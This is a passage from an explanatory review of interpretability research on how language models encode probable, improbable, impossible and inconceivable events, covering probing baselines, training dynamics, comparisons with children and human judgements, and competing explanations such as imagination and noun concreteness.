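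On the laptop pairs, any baseline that ignores word order must give both sentences of a pair the same score, so its accuracy is 50%. A baseline that also uses word roles could reach about 90%, judging by the co-occurrence program, which would leave the direction only about 10 points of possible improvement.

Another control runs the same sentences through an untrained model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and refitted the probes to statements about animals. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes alone were not creating the separation. Lepori and colleagues use random vectors in a trained model, which doesn't test this. Repeating their procedure with random weights would show how well a direction can separate the statements just because different words produce different activations.

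### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A direction that beats the floor on neatly written sentences may still depend on that neatness. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this for truth in ten models by altering true and false statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also negated some statements, which reverses the correct answer. They then fitted new probes to the altered statements, so a mismatch between an old probe and the new sentences could not explain a lower score.

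In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods tried separated true from false well on simple statements in their original form, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered them considerably even though it did not make the text measurably less predictable. Negation had almost no effect on a nonlinear probe. Together with the failures in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, this result suggests that a model can separate true from false in both plain and negated statements without using the same direction for both.

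Haller and colleagues infer that the models' representations of truth are brittle, but part of the loss could have other causes. Inserting a punctuation mark after every five characters breaks up words, so a model may fail to interpret the statement at all. They also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to interpret a garbled sentence, the information might be present in a later layer. They did not test natural paraphrases, which they note are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

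Modal sentences are easier to paraphrase. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" can become "Someone used fire to chill a drink" without changing category. This version would be a particularly useful test because both sentences of a pair would end in "drink". In the source pairs, the decisive word comes just before the full stop, so some of the difference between activations may reflect that word itself.

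Applying the original direction to the paraphrases would show whether that direction is general. To find out whether the model still separates the categories at all, one could instead derive a new direction from the paraphrases, as Haller and colleagues do for truth.

### A checklist for transfer results

- Did the researchers fix the direction and the layer before testing the new sentences?
- Do the new sentences remove the most likely shortcut? For inconceivable events, this means using concrete nouns or making both endings abstract.
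- How many different pairs support each comparison, and do people agree on their labels?
- Does one direction succeed both where a shortcut gives the right answer and where it gives the wrong one?
- Does it beat a classifier fitted to the same labels using only the words?
- Could a single scale of plausibility produce the same scores?
- Does the score refer to ranking pairs or to labelling single sentences?
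- Does the result survive a paraphrase, especially one that moves the decisive word away from the end?

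## Tracking the distinctions across layers, training and model size

The transfer tests use finished models and one chosen layer for each comparison. Lepori and colleagues also repeat the extraction at every layer, at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, to see which distinctions appear first. They keep the sentences, the full stop and the difference-of-means method the same throughout, and vary one thing at a time:

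- **Layers.** They take the five models with at least 2 billion parameters and report the accuracy at each layer. They express depth as a fraction of the whole, because the models have different numbers of layers.
- **Training.** They use OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published regular checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and report the best layer at each checkpoint.
- **Size.** They put all 11 models into four groups, from under 1 billion parameters to over 5 billion, and again report the best layer.

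All the accuracies for separate pairs of categories come from cross-validation on the source set.

The researchers compute a new vector at each checkpoint, so their results show when *some* direction first separates two categories. The finished model's direction may appear later. Testing whether the direction stays the same would require applying the vector from one checkpoint to activations from another.

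### The order of appearance

Models separate the categories in the same order across layers, training and model size. They first separate inconceivable events from the other three categories, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The table compares this order with the gaps between people's average likelihood ratings for the same events.

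| Comparison | Order of appearance | Gap in human likelihood ratings (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable–inconceivable | first | 88.0 |
| Improbable–inconceivable | first | 41.4 |
| Impossible–inconceivable | first | 0.8 |
| Probable–impossible | second | 87.2 |
| Probable–improbable | third | 46.6 |
| Improbable–impossible | last | 40.6 |

Lepori and colleagues say that coarse distinctions come before fine ones. That fits the last three rows, where larger gaps come first. A single scale of likelihood would produce the same order, since the distance from probable to impossible is the sum of the two smaller steps.

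Likelihood can't explain why models distinguish inconceivable events first, because people rate inconceivable and impossible events as almost equally likely. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models may use statistical signs of broken selectional restrictions. A simpler possibility is that models learn early to recognise the abstract nouns in inconceivable events. This would also explain why the distinction appears in early layers. A model can identify "yesterday" as abstract from the word alone, but it has to combine "fire" with "chilled" to detect an impossible event. More generally, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a signal for coherence that is weak or absent at the input and grows with depth.

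The exact timing is less certain than the order. The training plot runs from about a hundred steps to a million on a logarithmic scale, but Lepori and colleagues don't say what accuracy counts as a distinction having appeared, or at which step any of them did. With 70 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so two curves that are close together could easily switch order if different sentences were used. The training results also come from a single model.

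Differences in training data could also explain part of the apparent effect of model size. All the models below 1 billion parameters are versions of GPT-2, and the two largest size groups contain no version of it. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, far less than the newer models. This difference could also explain part of the jump in transfer accuracy at about 2 billion parameters.

### Surprisal during training

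Hu and colleagues had already followed the same 70 items through training, but they measured surprisal. They used ten checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo-7B, from step 500 (2 billion tokens) to step 477,000 (2 trillion tokens). Ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using onto" separated from the rest first. Probable events separated from improbable ones, and impossible events from inconceivable ones, before improbable events separated from impossible ones.

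This matches the order inside OLMo-2-7B, but it's only weak confirmation because both studies use the same sentences. If abstract nouns make the inconceivable events easy to detect, they could have that effect in both measurements.

The two studies differ on the effect of model size. In the earlier work, average surprisal rose in the expected order even in the smallest GPT-2, and Lepori and colleagues note that it found no substantial differences with scale. Their own vectors, however, improve in larger models. In small models, the output probabilities can therefore already separate categories that the vectors separate poorly.

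### A comparison that training does not improve

The source set has no pairs in which word association favours the wrong answer. Michaelov and colleagues followed such pairs through training in Pythia, a family of models released for studying how abilities develop. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 checkpoints ranging from the untrained model to step 143,000, after nearly 300 billion tokens.

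On seven of the eight English comparisons, sentence probability generally became more accurate during training, and the larger models finished with the highest scores. The exception was the comparison between an unrelated but possible ending, such as a cure discovered by a guest, and a related but impossible one, such as a cure discovered by a medication. Accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any model size and, if anything, fell in the larger models as training went on.

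Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models rely more on association as they are trained on more data, and that the problem may grow with further training. The results support this for the Pythia models, but the largest of these is small by current standards, so applying the conclusion to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

### Why the inside can improve when the output doesn't

The additive model used earlier for sentence probability, $\Delta = a + b\,(r^{+} - r^{-})$ without its leftover term, shows how the two trends can coexist. Suppose that $a$, the contribution of possibility, and $b$, the influence of relatedness, both double during training:

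| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | $\Delta$, equally related endings | $\Delta$, impossible ending more related by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Late | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The model now has twice as much information about possibility. Its probabilities separate the equally related endings more clearly, but its probabilities for the hard pairs are wrong by a larger margin. A direction that represented only $a$ would improve for both kinds of pair.

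The two methods also take their measurements at different points in the sentence. Most of the difference in probability between "guest" and "medication" comes from the model's prediction at "the", before it has processed either word. The modal difference vector uses the activation at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence. Similarly, a person who has been reading about diseases might expect a medical word next, and only notice that medications don't discover anything when they reach "medication".

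Research on grammar shows that a model's internal signal can differ from sentence probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on ordinary sentences and artificially damaged ones. On test sets written by people, the probe predicted grammaticality better than sentence probability did, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability. It was worse than probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, so it wasn't just a better measure of everything that makes a sentence likely.

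For modality, the evidence of the gap comes only from the end of training, when the larger models' vectors succeed on pairs with misleading associations and sentence probability fails. Neither Lepori and colleagues nor Michaelov and colleagues tracked an internal direction on those pairs across checkpoints. Doing so in Pythia would show whether the internal distinction improves while the probabilities get worse.

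### The comparison with children

Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, the distinction that models learn last. Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. Children of all ages agreed with the adults that impossible events, such as turning applesauce back into an apple, could not happen. But they often said the same of merely improbable events, such as owning a pet zebra or drinking onion juice.

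Many other researchers have replicated this result, including in China and Iran, according to a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), *Denying the possible*. The children don't seem to misunderstand the word "could". In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked four- to seven-year-olds whether such events had ever happened, and the children mostly denied that too.

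Based on the order in which the distinctions emerge in their model, Hu and colleagues predict that children will distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones before they distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. Child psychologists have largely not tested this. The researchers stress that they aren't claiming a direct parallel between training a model and raising a child.

That caution is justified, because a similar order is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Almost any learner will separate very different things before similar ones. Lepori and colleagues cite earlier work, unrelated to possibility, in which neural networks learned coarse distinctions before fine ones.

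Low probability alone can't explain children's mistakes. Young children generally accept that someone could draw the only red marble from a bag with ten blue ones without looking, yet they deny that someone could have a pet zebra. They become more willing to accept the zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant, which suggests that they look for a similar case they already know. Nobody has shown that such precedents reduce a language model's difficulty with improbable events.

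The age at which a distinction appears also depends on the test. Both children and adults take longer to judge improbable events than impossible ones, and six- to eight-year-olds find it easier to imagine applesauce turning blue than turning back into an apple. Even toddlers react to apparent impossibility. In an experiment described in WBHM's *Impossible, you say?*, they usually remembered a toy's name if the toy had come out of a machine that seemed to contain no toys. So children who answer "no" to both improbable and impossible events may still distinguish them, much as a model's activations can contain a distinction that doesn't appear in its sentence probabilities. Comparing the two orders fairly would require similar tests for children and models.

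### How training could produce a direction

None of these results explains why predicting the next word should produce a linear encoding of possibility. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for a related property, truth. It starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, 2.09% of labelled events were marked as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was about twice that, 0.090%.

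A model can therefore improve its predictions by keeping track of whether a text has been accurate so far. To study this in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two statements, such as "France's capital: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the average loss on the second answer by

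$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In a simplified one-layer version, the model detects a false statement by comparing the answer with what it has memorised. When it processes "France", it subtracts a vector for France and adds one for the expected answer, Paris. When it processes the answer, it adds a vector for the country that the answer belongs to and subtracts one for the answer itself. With all weights equal to 1, the results are

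$$\text{Paris: } -\text{France} + \text{Paris} + \text{France} - \text{Paris} = 0,$$
$$\text{Rome: } -\text{France} + \text{Paris} + \text{Italy} - \text{Rome} \neq 0.$$

The true statement cancels out and the false one leaves a remainder. If the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the remainder has length 2.

This is a difference in length, and normalisation turns it into a difference along a direction. Suppose every activation also contains a fixed component of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. The total length is then 1 for the true statement and $\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ for the false one. Dividing by the total length leaves the fixed component at 1 for the true statement and reduces it to about 0.45 for the false one, so a threshold along that component separates them. Normalisation also makes the model more confident about its next answer after a true statement.

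A one-layer model with 512 subjects and $\rho = 0.99$ learned in two phases. It memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches. The linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model learned to lower its confidence in the memorised answer after a false statement. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English statements went through the same phases. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, also behaved as the theory predicts, giving the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones.

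Something similar could happen with possibility. Impossible events probably cluster in fairy tales and fantasy novels, so after a sentence about someone chilling a drink with fire, a model could improve its predictions by assigning more probability to further magic. Encoding impossibility at the full stop would then be useful, even though the model has already processed the unexpected event.

But nobody has shown that modal difference vectors arise this way. The mechanism for truth compares an answer with a single memorised one, whereas several answers can be possible. For example, someone can chill a drink with snow even though ice is more usual. The mechanism also has only two classes, so it doesn't predict the order in which four categories should separate. Ravfogel and colleagues say it is probably not the only way to produce an encoding of truth. Researchers could test the mechanism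 for modality directly by training models on the same sentences, with impossible events either clustered or scattered at random, and checking whether the direction appears only when they are clustered.

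## Comparing the directions with human judgement

The transfer tests score each direction against labels that researchers chose, but people often disagree with those labels and with one another. Some would call cleaning a floor with a hat impossible, and others would call it unlikely. Lepori and colleagues therefore also test whether their directions predict how people's judgements of a sentence are split. This requires a prediction for each sentence on its own, whereas the transfer tests only rank the two sentences in a pair.

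### Turning projections into predicted answers

They use three sets of human answers:

- the four-way labels for the source sentences, from Hu and colleagues' *Shades of Zero*
- the adults' judgements of whether events were possible, from Goulding and colleagues
- the labels "total nonsense" and "not total nonsense", from Hu and colleagues' *Making Sense of Nonsense*.

Lepori and colleagues project each sentence's activation onto three directions: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They chose these three to avoid redundant projections.

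The three projections, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, place each sentence at a point in a three-dimensional space. A logistic regression then converts the point into a predicted share of people, $q_k$, for each possible answer $k$:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}.$$

The researchers fit the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ to the human answers using soft labels. An ordinary (hard) label would name one correct category for each sentence. A soft label gives the share of people, $p_k$, who chose each answer, and the regression minimises

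$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

Suppose people split evenly between "improbable" and "impossible" in the example of the floor and the hat. Predicting 50% for each answer gives a loss of 1 bit, while predicting 90% and 10% gives about 1.74 bits. The loss is smallest when the predicted shares match the actual ones, so the regression does best when its predictions reflect how much people disagree.

To test the regression on unseen sentences, the researchers leave out one sentence, fit the regression to all the others, predict the answers for the missing one, and repeat this for every sentence. They do the same with the three baselines from the transfer tests. Sentence probability is at a slight disadvantage because it supplies only one feature, while the principal components, the random vectors and the modal difference vectors supply three each.

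In Brown University's article, Lepori says that when people split evenly between "impossible" and "improbable", the models also assigned roughly 50% probability. But the 50% comes from the regression, which was trained on human answers. The language model supplies only the projections, so the result doesn't show that the model would express the same uncertainty if asked.

### Three measures of fit

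The first measure is the correlation between the predicted and actual shares. The shares for each sentence add up to 100%, so the researchers leave out one answer, whose share follows from the rest. Lepori and colleagues warn that a method can achieve a fairly high correlation just by getting the clear cases right.

The second measure, mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. It penalises predictions that are in the right order but too high, too low or too close together.

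The third measure concerns disagreement. The entropy of a set of answers,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer, 1 bit if people divide evenly between two answers, and 2 bits if they divide evenly among four. A high correlation between predicted and actual entropies means that the regression predicts the most disagreement for the sentences that people disagree about most.

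Modal difference vectors generally did better than all the baselines on all three measures.

Random vectors are a better benchmark than a correlation of zero, because leaving out one sentence at a time can give an uninformative method a negative correlation. For example, a regression might ignore its features and always predict the average human judgement of its training sentences. Leaving out a sentence that most people call possible lowers that average, and leaving out one that most people call impossible raises it, so the predictions move in the opposite direction to the human judgements.

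### Six examples from Gemma-2-9B

Lepori and colleagues publish predictions for six of the Goulding sentences, all beginning "Someone is about to". The first three numerical columns show the actual and predicted shares of adults who call the event possible, and the last two show the squared errors.

| Event | People | Vectors | Probability | Error, vectors | Error, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
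| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.0900 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.0009 | 0.1225 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.0016 | 0.2704 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.0036 | 0.1681 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.0196 | 0.0100 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.3025 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.011 | 0.161 |

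For staying awake for 5 years, the error from sentence probability is more than seven times the error from the vectors. For 5 days, sentence probability is slightly closer, but this does not show that it contains useful information about the sentence. Its predictions range only from 0.57 to 0.70, while the human shares range from 0.05 to 1.00. Any method that always predicts about 0.6 will be close when people divide roughly evenly. The human share for 5 days is also uncertain, because with 40 respondents a share near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

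A baseline that always predicts 0.60, the average human share for these six sentences, would have a mean squared error of 0.178. Sentence probability reduces that error by only about a tenth, while the vectors reduce it by about 94%.

Correlation alone would make sentence probability look much better. Across the six sentences, its predictions have a correlation of 0.55 with the human shares, compared with 0.99 for the vectors. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so it can be high even when they are almost the same for every sentence. Sentence probability also puts the sentences about staying awake in the wrong order, predicting that 5 hours is slightly less possible than 5 years.

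The vectors do worst on the "5 years" sentence. Their prediction of 0.25 implies an entropy of 0.81 bits, or substantial disagreement, but people's answers have an entropy of only 0.29 bits because nearly everyone called the event impossible. Lepori and colleagues chose the six sentences as illustrations, so the errors may be larger across the whole dataset.

### How much each direction contributes

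Lepori and colleagues remove one feature at a time to test whether the regression needs all three. For the four-way answers about the source sentences, removing any of the three significantly lowers the correlation and raises the squared error. The correlation between entropies depends most on the probable–improbable feature. For the other two datasets, removing a single feature has no significant effect.

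Lepori and colleagues conclude that some of the features are enough to predict a choice between two answers. This is reasonable, since separating four answers takes more information than separating two. But the study tested only five models, so a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance.

The ablations matter most for the impossible–inconceivable direction, since no transfer test includes a pair contrasting those two categories. This direction contributes significantly only in the dataset it came from. The Goulding sentences include no inconceivable events, and the "total nonsense" statements include no impossible ones.

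Success on the source sentences is weaker evidence for another reason. The researchers derive the directions from all 70 items, and they don't describe deriving new ones each time they leave a sentence out of the regression. If they reused the same directions, each sentence helped to determine the directions used to predict its own answers. For the $i$-th pair, with difference $d_i$, the projection onto the average difference is

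$$d_i \cdot \bar{v} = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{70} + \frac{1}{70}\sum_{j \neq i} d_i \cdot d_j.$$

The first term is positive even if the 70 pairs have nothing in common. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, and unrelated vectors in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. If the differences were unrelated, equally long and spread evenly over the whole space, the first term would be about seven times the typical size of the second. A direction made of pure noise could then separate most of the pairs that produced it. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. This effect also can't explain why the regression would predict which sentences divide people. But the random-vector baseline doesn't have the same advantage, so part of the gap on the source sentences could be artificial. Deriving the directions again without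 the missing item would solve the problem.

The other two datasets avoid this problem because the directions were not derived from their sentences, though both datasets have other limits. For the "total nonsense" dataset, Hu and colleagues combined 12 predicates, such as "feeling regretful", with four types of noun to make 48 statements. Forty people judged 12 statements each, which gives about ten judgements per statement. If 68% of all people would call a statement nonsense, the share in a sample of ten would typically differ from that by about 15 percentage points. Even a method that predicted the true share exactly would therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.02 on such statements.

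### What the directions correlate with

Predicting people's answers doesn't reveal what a direction responds to. In their last study, which they call exploratory, Lepori and colleagues correlate the three projections with human ratings of sentences. The likelihood ratings are for the source sentences. Most of the other ratings come from Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), whose *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* includes 2,000 short, varied sentences. People rated these on seven-point scales for properties including:

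- imageability, or how easy the sentence is to visualise
- how much it brings to mind physical objects or physical causes and effects
- how much it brings to mind places, natural scenes or environments
- whether it makes sense, and whether it is grammatical
- how stimulated or how happy it makes the reader feel
- how much it brings to mind other people's thoughts and experiences
- how likely it is to occur in conversation.

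The three directions have different patterns of correlation:

| Direction | Main correlations |
|---|---|
| Probable–improbable | judged likelihood of the event |
| Improbable–impossible | judged likelihood, imageability, making sense, grammaticality |
| Impossible–inconceivable | imageability, physical objects, places |

The first result is reassuring but expected. Average likelihood ratings for the four categories run from 92 down to 4, so any direction that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate with likelihood. A more informative test would be whether the direction also ranks events *within* a category, for example by placing the likelier improbable events closer to the probable ones.

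The improbable–impossible direction correlates with so many properties that, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell what distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. The direction could combine several cues or represent something that none of the ratings measure directly.

The researchers report absolute correlations averaged over the models, which hides their signs. A direction that assigned higher values to vivid sentences in one model and to dull ones in another would still have a high average. Even unrelated quantities have a positive average absolute correlation by chance, and it is larger in small samples. It is about 0.24 for 12 sentences, compared with less than 0.02 for 2,000. One of the ratings, a ranking by how likely the sentences seem, covers only 12 sentences, so a weak correlation with it would be little evidence of a relationship.

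### The imagination hypothesis

Lepori and colleagues think the third direction's correlations suggest that people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones by trying to imagine them. Someone can picture a glass growing frosty over a flame, even though this never happens, but it is hard to know what to picture when a drink is chilled with yesterday. The first version of the paper used the term "mental imagery", and the final version uses the broader term "imagination".

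Psychologists have studied imagination as a way of distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones, but Lepori and colleagues note that its role in identifying inconceivable events is unknown. Although the distinction between improbable and impossible events is better studied, no theory yet decisively explains why children deny that improbable events can happen, according to Goulding and colleagues' review.

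Lepori and colleagues connect their hypothesis with David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which endorsed the maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". People can form an idea of a golden mountain, so one could exist, but they regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because they can't form an idea of it. Chilling a drink with fire violates the laws of nature, but a person can imagine it, so it isn't *absolutely* impossible by this standard. Hume's test therefore divides statements in nearly the same place as the boundary between the impossible and inconceivable categories.

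Stephen Yablo (1993), in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?*, made the idea more precise: a person finds a statement conceivable if they can imagine a world that they take to make it true, and inconceivable if every world they can imagine seems to make it false. How this applies to nonsense depends on the dispute about category mistakes. If "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" is meaningful but bound to be false, every imaginable world makes it false, so it is inconceivable. If it is meaningless, no world makes it true or false, so it is neither conceivable nor inconceivable.

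Hume and Yablo asked whether being able to imagine something is evidence that it is possible. The new hypothesis is about psychology, so it could be true even if imagination is a poor guide to possibility, as long as people rely on imagination when they sort sentences.

Imagining something also doesn't always mean picturing it. René Descartes pointed out that people understand what a thousand-sided figure is, although they can't picture one distinctly. A sentence about a central bank changing its inflation target is similarly hard to picture but easy to understand. The ratings measure how easily people can visualise a sentence, so they support the first version's wording about mental imagery more directly than the broader claim about imagination.

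### A rival explanation: concrete nouns

The impossible–inconceivable direction might encode how concrete a sentence's nouns are rather than whether the sentence is nonsense. This is an inference from the design of the source set, not a published result. In that set, only the inconceivable events depend on abstract nouns, so averaging the differences between impossible and inconceivable sentences could produce a direction for concreteness even if the model had no representation of nonsense.

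Concreteness would also explain all three of the direction's main correlations. Sentences with concrete nouns are usually easier to visualise, and they bring to mind physical objects and places. The ratings therefore can't show whether the direction represents imaginable events or concrete nouns.

One result favours the rival explanation. If the direction separated nonsense from everything else, it should correlate with ratings of whether a sentence makes sense. Lepori and colleagues don't list those ratings among its main correlations, and they describe its correlations as selective. The 2,000 sentences vary enough in how much sense they make for the improbable–impossible direction to correlate with the ratings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a sentence can make little sense for many reasons besides a broken selectional restriction.

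Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations without writing any new sentences. Published concreteness ratings exist for tens of thousands of English words, so they could calculate the average concreteness of the nouns in each of the 2,000 sentences. They could then check whether imageability still correlates with the projection after accounting for concreteness. If $r_{pi}$ is the correlation between projection and imageability, $r_{pc}$ that between projection and concreteness, and $r_{ic}$ that between imageability and concreteness, the remaining correlation is

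$$r_{pi \mid c} = \frac{r_{pi} - r_{pc}\,r_{ic}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pc}^2)(1 - r_{ic}^2)}}.$$

For example, with made-up values of $r_{pi} = 0.5$, $r_{pc} = 0.6$ and $r_{ic} = 0.8$, the result is $0.02 / 0.48 \approx 0.04$. The correlation of 0.5 with imageability would be almost entirely due to concreteness.

### Mismatched types

*Making Sense of Nonsense*, by Hu and colleagues, offers a third explanation, which compares inconceivable statements to type errors in programming, such as asking a computer for the square root of the word "armadillo". This explanation doesn't rely on imagination or on the concreteness of individual nouns. The paper arranges types of things in a small tree that first separates concrete things from abstract ones. It then divides concrete things into animate and inanimate, and abstract things into numbers and quantities. Animate and inanimate things are neighbours in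 this tree, so the statement about a shirt surprised by a news article mixes closer types than the one about a number that writes a play.

To test whether distance in the tree matters, Hu and colleagues had 56 people rank 12 statements by likelihood. People ranked the sensible statements highest, those that confused neighbouring types next, and those that confused distant types lowest. The researchers suggest that people try to reinterpret the mismatched part, much as some programming languages treat the number 2 as text and join it to "armadillo" to make "2armadillo". Reinterpretation may be easier when the types are close.

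A similar ordering occurs in stories about magic, which suggests that distance between types matters for impossible events too. Goulding and colleagues report in their review that people in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* turn most often into animals, then plants, then inanimate objects, and least often into immaterial substances.

A mismatch is a relation between a noun and the rest of the sentence, so it can involve concrete nouns. "Taking the square root of a toddler" is nonsense although a toddler is concrete, and "taking the square root of the number 16" makes sense although 16 is abstract. The source set has the opposite pattern, with abstract nouns in the nonsensical statements and concrete nouns in the sensible ones.

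### Sentences that would decide between them

Statements about someone working out the square root of a toddler and the square root of 16 would be a good first test. If the impossible–inconceivable direction encodes concreteness, the toddler statement should project closer to the impossible end. If it encodes either mismatched types or whether people can imagine the event, the statement about 16 should be closer to that end, because people can easily imagine that calculation. Neither statement describes an impossible event, though, so a direct test would need new pairs.

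The table shows which sentence each explanation would place closer to the impossible end in three possible comparisons.

| Comparison | Concreteness | Imagination | Mismatched types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swallowed a mountain / conjugated a mountain | little difference | swallowed | swallowed |
| Someone learned a language in a second / in a promise | little difference | second | second |
| The laptop bought the teacher / The committee amended its policy | laptop | probably laptop | committee |

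The first two comparisons each pair an impossible event with an inconceivable one, and the last nouns in each pair are either both concrete or both abstract. These comparisons would separate concreteness from the other two explanations. Researchers would need many such pairs and would have to balance the verbs for concreteness too, because "swallow" is more concrete than "conjugate".

The third comparison would help to separate imagination from mismatched types. A laptop buying a teacher breaks a selectional restriction but would be easy to draw as a cartoon, whereas a committee amending its policy makes sense but is harder to picture. The prediction for imagination is only a probable one because it depends on whether imagining an event requires picturing it. Researchers could ask people to rate how easily they can picture the event in each sentence and how easily they can imagine it happening,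 then see which rating better predicts the projection.

Even a clear answer about the model wouldn't test the hypothesis about people, because a model might separate the categories by concreteness while people use imagination, or the reverse. In the equivalent experiment with people, participants would label the same sentences "impossible" or "nonsense", and researchers would test whether their imagination ratings predict the labels after accounting for concreteness. It would be especially useful to include people with aphantasia, who have little or no voluntary visual imagery. If they sort the sentences as well as everyone else, telling impossible events from inconceivable ones can't depend on mental pictures.

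## Telling impossibility apart from falsehood and nonsense

"Someone chilled a drink using snow" is possible and almost certainly true, since somebody somewhere has surely done it. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" is impossible and therefore false. The other source sentences have the same form, so nearly all the possible events make true sentences and the impossible ones make false sentences. A direction that tracked only truth, or only how odd a sentence is, could therefore separate the possible sentences from the impossible ones.

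These properties are easier to distinguish in sentences about a particular person, because a possible event may never have happened. Napoleon went to Egypt, for example, and could have gone to Australia but never did.

| Sentence | True? | Allowed by the laws of nature? | Free of contradiction? | Makes sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon visited Egypt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Napoleon visited Australia | no | yes | yes | yes |
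| Napoleon visited the Sun | no | no | yes | yes |
| Napoleon visited Egypt without going there | no | no | no | yes |
| Napoleon visited a square root | no | no | disputed | no |

A direction that separates Egypt from the Sun could reflect either falsehood or impossibility. To find out which, a researcher can derive one direction from pairs like Egypt and Australia, which differ in truth, and another from pairs like Australia and the Sun, which are both false but differ in possibility, then test each direction on the other's pairs. If impossibility were just extreme falsehood, the truth direction would place the Sun further toward the false end than Australia.

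A second measure is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

### How to read an AUC

Research on truth and answerability usually reports AUC, which compares every statement of one kind with every statement of the other. If the two kinds have $n_A$ and $n_B$ statements, with scores $a_i$ and $b_j$, then

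$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i > b_j\right],$$

with ties counting as half. This is a harder test than ranking minimal pairs. In the earlier example of drinks and cakes, the direction ranked both minimal pairs correctly but put the impossible sentence about drinks above the possible one about cakes. Only three of the four comparisons are right, so the AUC is 0.75.

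An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't consistently rank one kind of statement above the other. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the scores rank the two kinds in the opposite order from the one expected. Reversing the sign of the direction would turn an AUC of 0.20 into 0.80, so the two values are equally informative.

Some versions of AUC hide this difference. Du and Hu, who studied unanswerable mathematics and programming questions, use an orientation-invariant version that reports 0.20 as 0.80. This is reasonable for testing whether two classes can be separated at all, but it makes a reversed order look like a success.

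### Fifteen topics, five kinds of statement

The first version of Lee's study, which supplied the evidence on activation length, had no category for statements that are merely false. The revised version, from August 2026, adds a set of 15 topics and expresses each topic in five ways:

- a truth
- a contingent falsehood, which is false but could have been true
- an improbable claim
- a semantic anomaly, which is roughly an inconceivable statement
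- a necessary falsehood, which could not have been true at all.

All the following results come from the revised version. The model is again Gemma 3 4B.

| Direction | Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | impossible and true statements | 0.93 |
| Truth | impossible and false statements | 0.20 |
| Impossibility | necessary and contingent falsehoods | 1.00 |

The "impossible" statements here are the necessary falsehoods. Lee tested the impossibility direction on topics that had played no part in deriving it.

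With 15 statements of each kind, the AUC is based on 225 pairs, each matching an impossible statement with a contingent falsehood. If Lee expected impossible statements at the false end in both of the first two rows, the 0.20 means that the impossible statement was nearer that end in only 45 pairs and the contingent falsehood was nearer in the other 180. An uninformative direction would typically score within about 0.11 of 0.5 on a sample this size, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

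Made-up coordinates show how all three results can hold at once. Let the first coordinate represent truth and the second impossibility:

| Statement | Truth | Impossibility |
|---|---|---|
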